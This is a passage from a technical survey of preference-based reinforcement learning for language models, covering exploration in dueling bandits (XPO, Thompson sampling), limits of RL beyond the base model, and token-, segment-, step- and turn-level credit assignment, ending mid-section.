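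Critics object that GSPO treats a long chain of reasoning as a single unit. *HISPO* (2026) proposes separate ratios for segments of a response. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that a single ratio obscures which tokens deserve credit, and that the narrow clipping range GSPO often needs can slow learning. The objection about credit applies almost equally to GRPO, because its token ratios measure how much the policy has changed, not how useful each token was. For tasks with several turns, Zheng and colleagues offer a variant, GSPO-token, that keeps the single ratio but allows a different advantage for each token. It is identical to GSPO when all the advantages are equal. Developers still use GSPO. For example, *Glasseek* (2026), a recipe for training models that search for information, bases its reinforcement learning on it.

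## Which responses to sample and compare

Policy gradients, on-policy DPO and repeated rejection sampling learn from whatever responses the current policy generates. When every judgement costs money, a developer may do better to choose the responses deliberately. In bandit theory, this choice is a trade-off between exploration (trying responses of uncertain quality) and exploitation (using those that already look good).

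### Regret

In each round t of a dueling bandit, the learner sees a prompt x_t, picks two responses, y_t and y_t′, and finds out which one wins. Its regret after T rounds is the reward it gave up by not choosing the best response, y*, both times:

Regret(T) = Σ_t [ r(x_t,y*) − ½·( r(x_t,y_t) + r(x_t,y_t′) ) ]

In the four-response example, where A, B, C and D have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, comparing C with D incurs a regret of 0.5, and comparing A with B incurs a regret of 2.5. Comparing D with itself incurs no regret but gives the learner no information.

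*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) defines regret for the KL-regularized contextual bandit, in which the learner chooses a policy π_t in each round:

Regret(T) = Σ_t [ J(π*) − J(π_t) ]

J is the standard KL-penalized objective, so each term of the regret equals β·KL(π_t‖π*), averaged over prompts. At β = 1, the regret per round in the example is 0.55 for the reference model and 0.85 for a policy that always answers D. The optimal policy has no regret, even though it keeps sampling different responses and produces A 9 per cent of the time.

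Regret matters most when a chatbot learns from live users, who have to read the bad responses. A developer who pays annotators cares more about how good the final policy is. The two goals are related. If total regret over T rounds grows like √T, the average shortfall per round shrinks like 1/√T, and the best policy found along the way is at least as good as the average.

### A better response that never appears

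Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a plain one with reward 0 and an excellent one with reward 1. The reference model gives the excellent response one time in a million. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy gives it 99.8 per cent of the time, because exp(1/0.05) is about 485 million.

On-policy DPO draws both responses from its current policy, which starts as the reference model. It almost always compares the plain response with itself, so the policy doesn't change. After 1,000 comparisons, there is a 0.2 per cent chance that the excellent response has appeared at least once.

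*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result. For any β below about 0.087, it constructs a two-response problem in which on-policy DPO has a fair chance of staying at least 1/8 short of the optimum for ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds. That is about 260 rounds at β = 0.02, 134,000 at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005. PPO has the same weakness because it also samples from its own policy.

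This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that fresh samples improve coverage from round to round. Their rate for on-policy DPO still contains the coverage coefficient C, which is about a million in this example. Fresh samples help a policy build on good responses only after it has produced one.

### Exploratory preference optimization

Xie and colleagues' algorithm, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss to encourage exploration. It uses the KL-regularized objective, which Xiong and other theorists had studied in 2023. Each round has three steps:

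1. The program draws one response to a new prompt from the current policy and another, ỹ, from the reference model.
2. A judge picks the better response, and the program adds the pair to the dataset.
3. The program finds the policy that minimises the following loss over all the pairs so far:

loss = α·Σ log π(ỹ|x) − Σ log σ( s(y_w) − s(y_l) )

The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss, where s is a response's implicit reward. The first sum pushes the policy to make the reference model's responses less likely, and α sets how strongly.

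This implements a standard principle in bandit theory, optimism in the face of uncertainty. The learner acts as if the best world compatible with its data were the real one. It then either earns a high reward or learns that it was wrong. The link to the loss comes from DPO's formula for the reward, which rearranges to

β·log Z(x) = r(x,ỹ) − β·log( π*(ỹ|x)/π_ref(ỹ|x) )

The left-hand side is the value of the optimal policy. For a given reward, a lower probability for ỹ implies a higher value, because a better response than ỹ must exist. Among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, the extra term therefore favours the one that implies the highest value.

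In the two-response example, comparing the plain response with itself gives the same DPO loss under any policy, so only the extra term affects the update, and it moves probability to the excellent response. In the next round, the policy is likely to generate that response, and the judge compares it with a plain one from the reference model. If the judge had found it worse, the DPO loss would have brought its probability back down.

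Drawing the second response from the reference model is important because, if both came from a new policy that always gives the same excellent response, the program would compare that response with itself and get no data on whether it is better than the reference model's responses. Xie and colleagues note that sampling both from the current policy can prevent exploration even when the reference model has good coverage.

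#### The guarantee

The proof assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, that the set Π of policies the model can represent includes the KL-regularized optimum, and that β·|log(π/π_ref)| never exceeds a limit V for any policy in Π. With a suitable α, the best policy found in T rounds satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ and apart from a constant factor,

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ (V + R)·exp(2R)·√( C_cov·log(|Π|T/δ)·log²T / T )

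where R is the range of the rewards and |Π| is the number of policies. To choose the best policy, a developer needs separate validation data.

C_cov, the coverability coefficient, measures how well any single distribution μ could cover all the policies in Π:

C_cov = min_μ max_{π,y} π(y|x)/μ(y|x)

In the two-response example, C_cov is at most 2 because μ can be chosen to give each response half the time, whereas the reference model's coverage is about a million. The bound has no factor of exp(1/β), so XPO avoids the long wait that makes on-policy DPO fail.

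The guarantee is less reassuring for real language models, because C_cov can be as large as the number of possible responses and is small only if the policies in Π have a lot in common. The proof also assumes that the program finds the exact minimum of the loss, and Xie and colleagues expect finding it to become harder as β shrinks. They report that, in a preliminary experiment, XPO matched other versions of DPO with significantly fewer comparisons.

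### Why a KL penalty makes learning easier

In an ordinary bandit without a penalty, the usual regret after T rounds is proportional to √T. The hardest problems have two responses whose rewards differ by about 1/√T. The learner needs about T observations to tell them apart, and until then it may lose about 1/√T in reward every round, which adds up to about √T.

*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that regret can grow only like log T over T rounds when the objective includes a KL penalty with weight β. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies log T by only 1.5, compared with 10 for √T. In the paper's algorithm, the learner samples a response from its policy, observes a noisy score, and fits a reward function to all the scores by least squares. It then adds a bonus for uncertainty to the fitted rewards and reweights the reference model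 by exp((reward + bonus)/β) to get its next policy. The theorem applies to numerical scores, not to comparisons between responses.

The improvement is possible because small errors in the fitted rewards cost much less under a KL penalty. Without one, the learner picks a single response, so a small error can make it pick the wrong one and lose an amount proportional to the error. With a penalty, the same error only shifts some probability between responses. Near the optimum, the loss is roughly

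(variance of the reward errors)/(2β)

so halving the errors cuts the loss to a quarter. In the four-response example at β = 1, overestimating D's reward by 0.2 costs 0.0050 per round, and overestimating it by 0.1 costs 0.0012. If errors shrink like 1/√t, the loss in round t shrinks like 1/t, and these losses add up to about log T.

The penalty also keeps the learner exploring. If rewards lie between 0 and R, reweighting by exp(reward/β) leaves each response with at least exp(−R/β) times its reference probability. At β = 1 and R = 3, this minimum is 5 per cent of the reference probability.

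Both benefits disappear when β is small, because dividing by β magnifies the effect of errors and exp(−R/β) becomes negligible. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) derives the rates for K actions and no prompts. Regret is at most about (K/β)·log²T, and no algorithm can do better than about (K/β)·log T. When the penalty is weak, the rate returns to about √(KT). Ignoring logarithms, the two rates are equal when β is about √(K/T), which is 0.02 for four actions and 10,000 rounds. Logarithmic regret therefore doesn't help a developer who wants the policy to move far from the reference model. On-policy DPO is also most likely to miss good responses in that case.

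### Adding existing comparisons

Developers often have a large set of old comparisons and can collect only a limited number of new ones. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* combines the two by adding γ pairs from the old dataset to XPO's loss in each round, so the algorithm is the same as XPO when γ = 0.

Its analysis shows how much the old pairs can help when rewards are linear in d known features. With T comparisons, either all old or all new, every algorithm has a worst-case shortfall of at least about d/√T. The hybrid method's shortfall after T new comparisons is at most about

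√( d·d_hyb / T )

apart from factors for the range of the rewards, where d_hyb is the number of feature directions that the old pairs barely cover. If there are 100 features and the old pairs cover all but 25 directions well, the bound is half as large, so the method needs a quarter as many new comparisons for the same guarantee. The old pairs don't have to include good responses. Comparisons between two poor responses can still help the learner estimate features that good responses share.

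The paper presents this as beating the lower bounds for using only old data or only new data. The comparison is somewhat generous, because T doesn't count the old pairs that the hybrid method uses, and because there is no improvement when the dataset has poor coverage, since then d_hyb = d. The experiment used a synthetic problem with 500 responses and 100 features, and no language model. The hybrid method started with 500 old pairs and, counting those, ended closer to the optimum than the other methods did with the same total number of pairs.

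### Choosing pairs to save labels

A program can generate many candidate responses and ask the judge to compare the most useful pair, without changing the policy's loss. Choosing that pair requires a measure of the reward model's uncertainty. The usual choice is an ensemble of small networks that share a language model's internal representation of the text but start from different random weights. Their predictions tend to be similar for responses like those in the data and to differ for unfamiliar ones.

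Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, compared four ways to select two of 100 responses from Gemini Nano, a small Google model:

- Passive sampling takes two responses at random, as ordinary RLHF does.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses with high predicted rewards and ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax picks the pair on which the ensemble disagrees most about which response would win.
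- Double Thompson sampling picks one of the ensemble's ten networks at random and takes the response it scores highest, then does the same with another random draw until it has two different responses.

Double Thompson sampling did best, matching the performance of 30,000 passive comparisons with about a tenth as many. Infomax did well at first but later fell far behind, possibly because it also compares responses that are clearly not the best. For example, if every network ranks D first but their predictions for A and B differ, infomax may compare A and B. Double Thompson sampling compares responses that at least one network ranks first, unless repeated draws keep producing the same one.

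For one test prompt not used in training, the judge preferred one response to another 57.5 per cent of the time. The reward model trained with Boltzmann exploration ended up favouring the less preferred response. The one trained with double Thompson sampling also favoured it at times, but its ensemble remained uncertain, and training on comparisons from other prompts corrected the mistake.

This experiment trained only the reward model, not the language model, and the final system returned the best of 100 responses. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) also applied Thompson sampling to a contextual dueling bandit, but did so to align the language model online.

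In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained both models continuously, using a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma. For each prompt, the program generated 16 responses and used an infomax rule with an ensemble of 100 networks to pick a pair to compare. For a prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, the rule picked "positive" and "Neutral". The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", because choosing between them would reveal almost nothing about the right answer.

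With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched ordinary offline RLHF with 200,000. Part of the gain came from continuous updating, since a version that chose pairs at random also clearly beat offline training. Continuous training tended to collapse after a while, which Asghari and colleagues prevented by adding a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal. They also tried updating the policy without a reward model, as on-policy DPO does, but could not make it competitive.

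They predict that a million comparisons would give the same result as a billion under offline training, a 1,000-fold gain. They got this figure by extending fitted curves to a billion comparisons, 5,000 times as many as they used. The tenfold gain is much better supported. Asghari and colleagues estimate earlier gains from active exploration at two to five times.

Both Google experiments used reward models instead of people to judge responses. These reward models were built on larger Gemini models and trained on human preference data, and they made random choices according to the Bradley–Terry model. In each experiment, the same simulated judge also measured the results. The experiments show that choosing pairs well reduces the number of labels needed when the judge has one consistent set of rewards. The saving could be smaller with real annotators, who may disagree most about the same unusual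 responses for which an ensemble's predictions are uncertain. The method also generates 16 or 100 responses for each comparison instead of two, which is worthwhile only if labels are expensive relative to computation.

### Can training go beyond the base model?

Choosing pairs cleverly doesn't help if none of the candidates is good. This is related to a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning can teach a language model anything new or only makes it more likely to give answers it could already produce.

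Much of the dispute concerns pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts solves a problem. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential 2025 result by Yue and colleagues, in which models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models when k was small, but the base models caught up as k grew. This suggests that training mainly makes existing abilities more reliable. Chaudhry found a similar pattern with counting puzzles, as did Kruszewski and colleagues with Lean proofs.

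#### A worst-case limit

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) prove in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* that this limit can be severe when a verifier checks only complete responses. In their model, next-token probabilities depend on a weighted sum of fixed features. Each prompt has exactly one correct response of N tokens from a vocabulary of k, so a random guess is correct with probability k^−N.

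If the base model gives the correct response with probability α, a form of policy gradient can reach an error of ε on such prompts with about 1/α + 1/ε calls to the verifier, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how clearly the features separate right tokens from wrong ones. The overall error depends on the prompts where the base model does worst. Suppose the model has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering correctly on 90 per cent of prompts and does no better than guessing on the rest. Reducing the error to just over 10 per cent takes on the order of 1,000 calls. Reducing it further can take about k^N calls, where k is the vocabulary size and N is the number of tokens in the response, which is 10^20 calls for a vocabulary of 10 and a response of 20 tokens.

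This lower bound applies to every algorithm, including those that choose responses adaptively. It is consistent with XPO's guarantee because C_cov can be as large as k^N in such a problem. Better pre-training doesn't generally avoid the bound, because until the base model has seen enough labelled examples to reach an error of ε by itself, it may do no better than guessing on the hardest prompts.

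If the verifier checks the response after every token, the learner can find the right first token before it looks for the second, so about N·k calls are enough to find the correct tokens, or 200 in the example.

The proof describes the worst case for a simple kind of model. Real problems usually have many acceptable solutions, and practice on easier problems may help a neural network with harder ones. However, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu found a similar pattern in Qwen3-8B on a set of mathematics problems. Post-training raised the probability of success on many problems, but both the base and the post-trained model failed completely on the hardest ones.

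#### Graded rewards

Clay and colleagues tested the limit by changing how likely a model was to show a behaviour before reinforcement learning. One task was to produce a particular film quotation. The right-or-wrong reward required the exact words, while the graded reward depended on how many edits separated the response from the quotation. The other task was to solve one problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with a graded reward that gave partial credit for five components of the solution. The table shows how often the models succeeded.

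| Task and model | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation, Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | – |
| Quotation, Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | – |
| Quotation, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | nearly 50% |
| Quotation, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | – |
| AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| AIME problem, same model trained to avoid the solution | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

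With a right-or-wrong reward, models that never succeeded at the start learned nothing. But the starting probability of success doesn't fully explain which models learned. Qwen2-7B on the quotation and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the AIME problem both started at just under 4 per cent, but only Qwen2-7B learned its task.

Clay and colleagues conclude that dense, accurate rewards can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows, and that the limit Yue and colleagues reported comes from sparse rewards. The AIME result supports only part of this. A model that succeeds on 3.92 per cent of attempts has a 99 per cent chance of solving the problem within 128 attempts, so it could already solve the problem by the pass@k standard. The model that started at zero relearned some of the steps, since its average graded reward rose to about 0.6, but it never reached the right answer. The experiment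 also trained and tested on the same problem, with a reward based on its known solution, and developers rarely have such a good reward for problems that nobody has solved.

A separate experiment with random rewards fits the view that training amplifies existing tendencies. After training on 100 mathematics prompts, Qwen2.5-Math-7B became more accurate, while OLMo 3's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86 to about 32 per cent. Clay and colleagues explain that random rewards on a narrow set of prompts reinforce the answers a model already tends to give, and Qwen's were more often right.

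Graded rewards do not necessarily require a token-level method. The edit distance in the quotation task is a single score for a complete response, so the problem is still a contextual bandit. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's model, a score equal to the number of correct tokens before the first mistake would also let a learner find the answer one token at a time. The exponential difficulty arises when every wrong response gets the same score, even one that is wrong only in its last token.

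## Long responses, tool use and conversations

A response may be thousands of tokens long, but the model has only one score to learn from, given at the end. If the model writes every token itself, choosing a response is still a bandit problem, though it is hard to tell which tokens contributed to the score. It is no longer a bandit problem when a user, a search engine or a test program replies between the model's actions.

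### Token credit from whole-response comparisons

DPO learns from comparisons of complete responses, but its implicit reward is a sum with one term for each token. *From r to Q* derives what these terms mean. Let V*(s) be the highest value, after KL penalties, that any policy can expect from prefix s onward. For the optimal policy,

β·log( π*(y_t|s_t) / π_ref(y_t|s_t) ) = r_t + V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t)

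The right-hand side is the token's advantage under the optimal policy. The advantages of all the tokens in a response add up to the total reward minus the value of the prompt, so DPO's loss is the same in the token-level MDP as in the bandit.

In the two-token example at β = 1, V* is 1.55 for the prompt, 0.55 after an opening u and 2.45 after an opening v. The terms for C, which consists of v and then u, are 0.90 and −0.45. They sum to the whole response's log-ratio of 0.45 and show that C opens well and ends badly. A perfectly trained DPO model would therefore assign credit to tokens without token-level labels. The information comes from comparing many responses that share the same openings.

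These terms don't show which tokens people valued. A judge who gives 2 points for an opening v and 1 for a final v makes the same choices as a judge who gives the whole score at the end, because the totals are equal. *From r to Q* builds on an older reward-shaping result that adding Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) to each token's reward, for any function Φ of the prefix, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Comparisons of complete responses can't distinguish such rewards either.

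The only direct evidence that real DPO models assign credit well is qualitative. In one test, researchers took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The token terms of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model changed mainly at these two errors. A few such examples do not establish how often the model finds errors.

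A second experiment used the token terms to guide generation. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step, and for an optimal DPO policy these are the ones with the best reward and future value. Keeping five partial responses raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15 per cent, as judged by GPT-4. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, which looks like over-optimization.

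### Reinforced Token Optimization

Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), the method in *DPO Meets PPO*, uses DPO's per-token terms as rewards for PPO. The developer first trains a DPO model on the comparisons, then uses PPO to train a separate policy. The reward for each token is β₁·log(π_DPO/π_ref) minus the usual KL penalty, and the last token's reward also includes a small reward model's score.

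The theoretical argument for RTO concerns how many responses a learner must try before it finds the best one. Each response has H tokens from a vocabulary of A tokens, and its score is the log-probability that a strong model assigns to it. The strong model assigns at least one response a probability of A^−ξ or more. The paper puts the number of responses the learner must try at A^H if it gets one score per response, and at A^min(ξ+1,H) if it gets a reward for every token. For A = 10, H = 20 and ξ = 2, these are 10^20 and 1,000.

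The proof rules out many responses at once. Token rewards let the learner compute the strong model's probability for every prefix it has tried. Once a prefix's probability falls below A^−ξ, no continuation of it can be the best response. But the proof undercounts these prefixes. If the strong model always gives the same 20-token answer, ξ is 0 and the bound is ten tries, yet the learner may need nine wrong tries at each position, or 180 in all. Multiplying the bound by H corrects this. The bound for the first example is then 20,000 tries, still far fewer than 10^20.

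A more serious problem is that the proof assumes the learner has the true token rewards, which are the strong model's own next-token log-probabilities. Comparisons of whole responses do not determine these rewards, because a reward that puts the whole score on the last token fits the same comparisons equally well. A learner that receives only this last-token reward again needs A^H tries. The result shows that good token rewards would be valuable, but not that RTO can obtain them.

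The paper's other theorem does cover learning from comparisons of complete responses, assuming that token rewards are linear in known features. A response's score is then linear in the sum of its token features, so fitting the rewards is the same logistic regression as in the bandit. As in the bandit, the guarantee depends on how well the data cover what the best policy would do, and it includes no exponential advantage for tokens.

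RTO nevertheless did well in experiments that started from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and used UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, and on Arena-Hard, corrected for style. SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't use a reference model.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 13.2% | 9.2% |
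| DPO | 17.4% | 13.2% |
| SimPO | 25.5% | 14.5% |
| PPO | 19.5% | 16.2% |
| RTO | 27.0% | 20.3% |
| RTO, rewards moved to the end of each sentence | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| RTO, all rewards moved to the last token | 21.1% | 13.1% |
| PPO, with token terms for shaping only | 27.5% | 19.2% |

The versions of RTO provide the clearest evidence. Moving all of the reward to the last token, without changing the total, lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 5.9 points. The shaping version subtracts the sum of the token terms from the last token's reward, so the total equals the reward model's score. It did about as well as RTO, so the gain came from distributing the reward across tokens, not from a better total.

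In the shaping version, the extra rewards from any token onward add up to the negative of the DPO score of the text before that token. This sum depends only on the earlier text, so it acts as a baseline, as PPO's critic does. That may explain why the token rewards help PPO use the existing preference information more efficiently, even though they add no new information. RTO reached PPO's final performance with about an eighth of the data.

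RTO requires a DPO training run and one more model to score every token. According to *DPO Meets PPO*, it still needs about as much compute overall as ordinary PPO, because the critic and the reward model can be much smaller. RTO's advantage over simpler methods is less consistent. SimPO, which needs no reinforcement learning, scored within 1.5 points of RTO on AlpacaEval 2 but 5.8 points below it on Arena-Hard.

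### Rewards for segments

A token is often only part of a word, and its contribution may depend on what follows. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore assigns rewards to short segments of text. A new segment starts wherever the fine-tuned model's prediction of the next token is especially uncertain, since words within a phrase are easier to predict than the start of a new one. The reward model scores each segment, and the average of these scores enters the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The method needs no labels beyond the usual preference comparisons.

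During PPO, the program spreads each segment's reward evenly over its tokens. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for three starting models.

| Unit that receives a reward | Phi3-mini, 3.8B | Phi3.1-mini, 3.8B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 18.9% | 14.9% | 16.3% |
| Whole response | 27.1% | 19.4% | 21.2% |
| Sentence | 25.6% | – | – |
| Token | 27.8% | 22.5% | 23.8% |
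| Segment | 31.1% | 26.2% | 25.1% |

Rewarding segments worked best with all three models, although its lead over rewarding tokens was only 1.3 points with Llama. Finer rewards were not always better. On Arena-Hard, Phi3-mini scored 27.2 per cent with a reward for each token, compared with 31.3 per cent with one reward per response.

The method is also sensitive to reward scaling. Segment scores vary with the segment's position in the response, so Yin and colleagues estimate a separate mean and spread for each position. Three simpler scaling methods lowered Phi3-mini's result from 31.1 per cent to between 17.3 and 20.3 per cent, well below ordinary PPO. Scoring segments with a reward model trained on whole responses lowered it further, to 14.4 per cent.

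Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, start from an ordinary reward model and estimate how much each token contributed to its score. They do this with SHAP and LIME, two methods that mask different tokens and measure how the score changes. They then search over 25 ways of weighting the results, testing each with a short training run. On UltraFeedback, the best combination beat the starting model in 64.8 per cent of comparisons, compared with 57.6 per cent for PPO with one reward at the end of each response. The other five optimized combinations ranged from 51.1 to 60.8 per cent, so the best result may be partly due to chance.

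### Rewards for reasoning steps

In mathematics, a natural unit to score is a step of the solution. A process reward model scores each step, whereas an outcome reward depends only on the final answer. Yin and colleagues point out that training a process reward model typically requires people to label every step. A ten-step solution then needs ten human judgements, while a program can check the final answer without any. Steps in a chat response or a summary also lack a clear standard of correctness.

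Process rewards can change which responses earn the most reward. Suppose each correct step earns 0.1 and a correct final answer earns 1. A solution with 20 trivial but correct steps and a wrong answer earns 2, while a five-step solution with the right answer earns 1.5. A developer can avoid this by rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance of success. These changes add up to the final outcome minus the initial chance of success, so adding trivial steps doesn't increase the total.

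*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses sampling to estimate the chance that a partial response will lead to the right answer. At each step of a training response, the current model generates nine continuations of the text so far, and the program counts how many reach the right answer. If two of nine succeed before a step and eight of nine after it, every token in that step gets an advantage of 0.67. The continuations are used only to estimate values, and the rest of the algorithm is PPO without its critic.

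Kazemnejad and colleagues tested VinePPO with RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K and MATH. It had higher test accuracy than PPO, RLOO, GRPO, rejection sampling fine-tuning and a version of DPO for both models on both datasets, with a larger gap on the harder MATH problems. All methods trained on 64 responses per question, not counting VinePPO's extra continuations.

The timing comparison with PPO includes VinePPO's extra sampling, which made each training iteration up to twice as long for the 7B model and five times as long for the 1.1B model. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy 1.51 times faster for the 7B model and 3.0 times faster for the 1.1B model, because it needed far fewer iterations. It also avoided the memory for PPO's critic, which is about 112 gigabytes for a 7B model, including the optimizer.

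The experiments also help explain why critic-free methods do so well against PPO. Kazemnejad and colleagues took five possible next steps from the same point, estimated the true value of each from 256 continuations, and checked whether the critic ranked the best one first. For most of training, the critic barely beat random choice, even though its explained variance, the usual statistic for judging a critic, was between 0.7 and 0.9 and suggested it was well trained. PPO's token-level credit was often wrong, which reduces its advantage over methods like GRPO that don't assign credit to individual tokens.

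Re-sampling takes a lot of computation for very long responses. A response twice as long has about twice as many steps, and the average continuation is also twice as long, so the program generates about four times as many extra tokens. The developer can reduce the computation by grouping several steps together, but credit is then assigned to each group instead of each step.

### When the best first reply is a question

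Suppose 60 per cent of users who write "How do I reset it?" mean a phone and 40 per cent mean a router. The model can give instructions for the phone at once or ask which device the user means. Instructions for the right device get a reward of 1, or 0.9 if the user had to answer a question first, and instructions for the wrong device get 0. The average reward is 0.9 for asking and 0.6 for guessing. But a judge who sees only the first reply might give the question 0.1, because it contains no instructions, and the guess 0.6.

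If the reference model asks the question in 10 per cent of its first replies and β is 0.1, the KL-regularized policy that is optimal for the judge's scores asks it less than 0.1 per cent of the time. If we replace those scores with the average final rewards and hold the second reply fixed, the optimal policy asks it 69 per cent of the time.

The value of asking also depends on what the model does next. If it ignored the user's answer and always gave instructions for the phone, asking would earn only 0.54. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that a rater can hardly judge a clarifying question without seeing how the user reacts and how the model uses that reaction.

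Comparing complete conversations solves this problem, but DPO's formula is no longer exact. The derivation in *DPO Meets PPO* contains an extra term for how much better or worse the replies were than expected, which vanishes only if the model writes all the text. Ignoring this term confuses lucky or unlucky replies with the quality of the model's choices. In the example, if people follow the Bradley–Terry model when choosing between a conversation in which the model guessed and one in which it began with a question, they prefer the guess 43 per cent of the time. DPO's estimate is then that asking is better by 0.28, close to the true 0.30. If all the rewards were ten times as large, the true gap would be 3 but DPO's estimate would be only 0.25, because people would still prefer the guess in most of the comparisons where it happened to be right.

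### Learning from complete conversations

Lang and colleagues developed an early method for this setting, multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO). It treats each turn as one action, and a preference model predicts which of two complete conversations is better. MTPO seeks a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, after allowing for the KL penalty. It therefore doesn't need the Bradley–Terry assumption. Its update resembles the reweighting formula for the bandit optimum:

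π_{t+1}(y|s) ∝ π_ref(y|s)^{αη} · π_t(y|s)^{1−αη} · exp(η·Q(s,y))

Here s is the conversation so far, y is the next reply, α sets the strength of the KL penalty, and η sets the size of the update. Q(s,y) is the probability that a conversation continuing with y beats a complete conversation from the current policy, minus KL penalties. The question in the example gets a high Q because it leads to a better answer. The practical version learns a critic with one value per turn.

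Tests of the method used simulated lessons, in which a teacher model explains a topic to a student model. The teacher isn't told in advance whether the student learns best from lectures, discussion or practical activities. Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences and judged 1,000 conversations for each comparison. MTPO-τ is a variant that compares the policy with a mixture of that policy and the reference model.

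| Comparison | 770M model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF beats single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO-τ beats single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| MTPO-τ beats multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

The first row is the best test of whether judging whole conversations helps, because both methods train on a reward model. It helped the smaller model only slightly. A stronger single-turn baseline compared two possible replies by continuing the conversation from each one to its end. Multi-turn RLHF still beat this baseline 59 per cent of the time, with another model as the judge. Lang and colleagues suggest that estimates made this way go out of date as the policy changes.

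In a second task, a model playing a car dealer tried to sell at the highest price. Learning from preferences between conversations gave an average price score of 57.1, close to the 58.4 from learning directly from the price. The models were small and older than the current generation, and simulated students and buyers may be easier to predict than people.

### Credit for each turn of an agent

An agent is a language model that works on a task through a series of tool calls, such as searches or commands. A trajectory is the complete record of its actions and the tools' replies. According to *Self-Credit* (2026), the standard way to train an agent is to apply GRPO to complete trajectories, each with a reward of 0 or 1. *TRACE* (2026) notes that this method can rank a successful trajectory above a failed one but can't separate useful tool calls from redundant or harmful ones within the same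 trajectory.

Suppose eight attempts begin with the same search. Four then open the best result, and three of these succeed. The other four repeat the search, and one succeeds. GRPO gives every turn in a successful attempt an advantage of 1 and every turn in a failed attempt −1, so the repeated search in the one lucky attempt gets full credit. The average advantage over the four attempts that repeated the search is −0.5, so GRPO discourages the repetition, but only after enough attempts for luck to average out. Longer tasks contain more turns and so need more attempts.

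Comparing attempts from the point where they diverge shows more directly which action works better. Attempts that open the result succeed 75 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those that repeat the search. GiGPO, a method listed in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), groups turns by state to make this comparison. It suits environments where the same state recurs, such as a shop website with a limited number of pages, but two conversations with users rarely reach exactly the same state.

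Other methods add a reward for each turn. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes MT-GRPO, which gives early turns credit for their own quality, such as how good a search was, and for part of the final outcome. Credit for later turns depends mainly on the outcome. The survey reports that this improved learning for tool-using agents. It describes using a single advantage for the whole trajectory as simple and robust but slow to assign credit to important early steps.

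*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) covers several more sources of turn rewards:

- SWEET-RL, from Meta, trains a critic that has access to information hidden from the agent.
- TARL asks a language model to judge each turn. It improved the success rate on τ-bench, a benchmark for tool-using agents, over strong baselines.
- ITPO derives turn rewards from final outcomes without a separate reward model. In tutoring and recommendation tasks, it was competitive with trained turn-level critics at a fraction of the computation.

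A judge who scores each turn for what it contains would again rank a guess above the clarifying question. In that example, the reference model's expected reward before the first reply is 0.63. Asking raises it to 0.9, so the question deserves credit of 0.27, while guessing lowers it to 0.6. Turn rewards are safer when they estimate the effect on the final outcome, or when a program can verify the turn, for example by checking that a tool call ran. *From Reasoning to Agentic* reports that a mixture of verified and judged rewards did significantly better than either kind alone, because it used each where it was most reliable.

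A long task can present both difficulties, since it may have many turns and many tokens in each. *VETTA* (2026) therefore trains a shared critic with one output for turns and another for tokens. It centers the token advantages within each response, so they distinguish between tokens while the turn advantage determines whether training reinforces or discourages the response as a whole. The paper reports strong overall success on four agent benchmarks.

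Most of this evidence comes from the methods' own developers, and the tasks and baselines vary. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* notes that evaluation still focuses on whether the whole task succeeded. A higher success rate shows that a method works, but not that it gave credit to the right turns. To check the credit, researchers would need to compare the estimated value of a turn with the results of many continuations from it, as in the test for VinePPO.

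### Selecting whole trajectories

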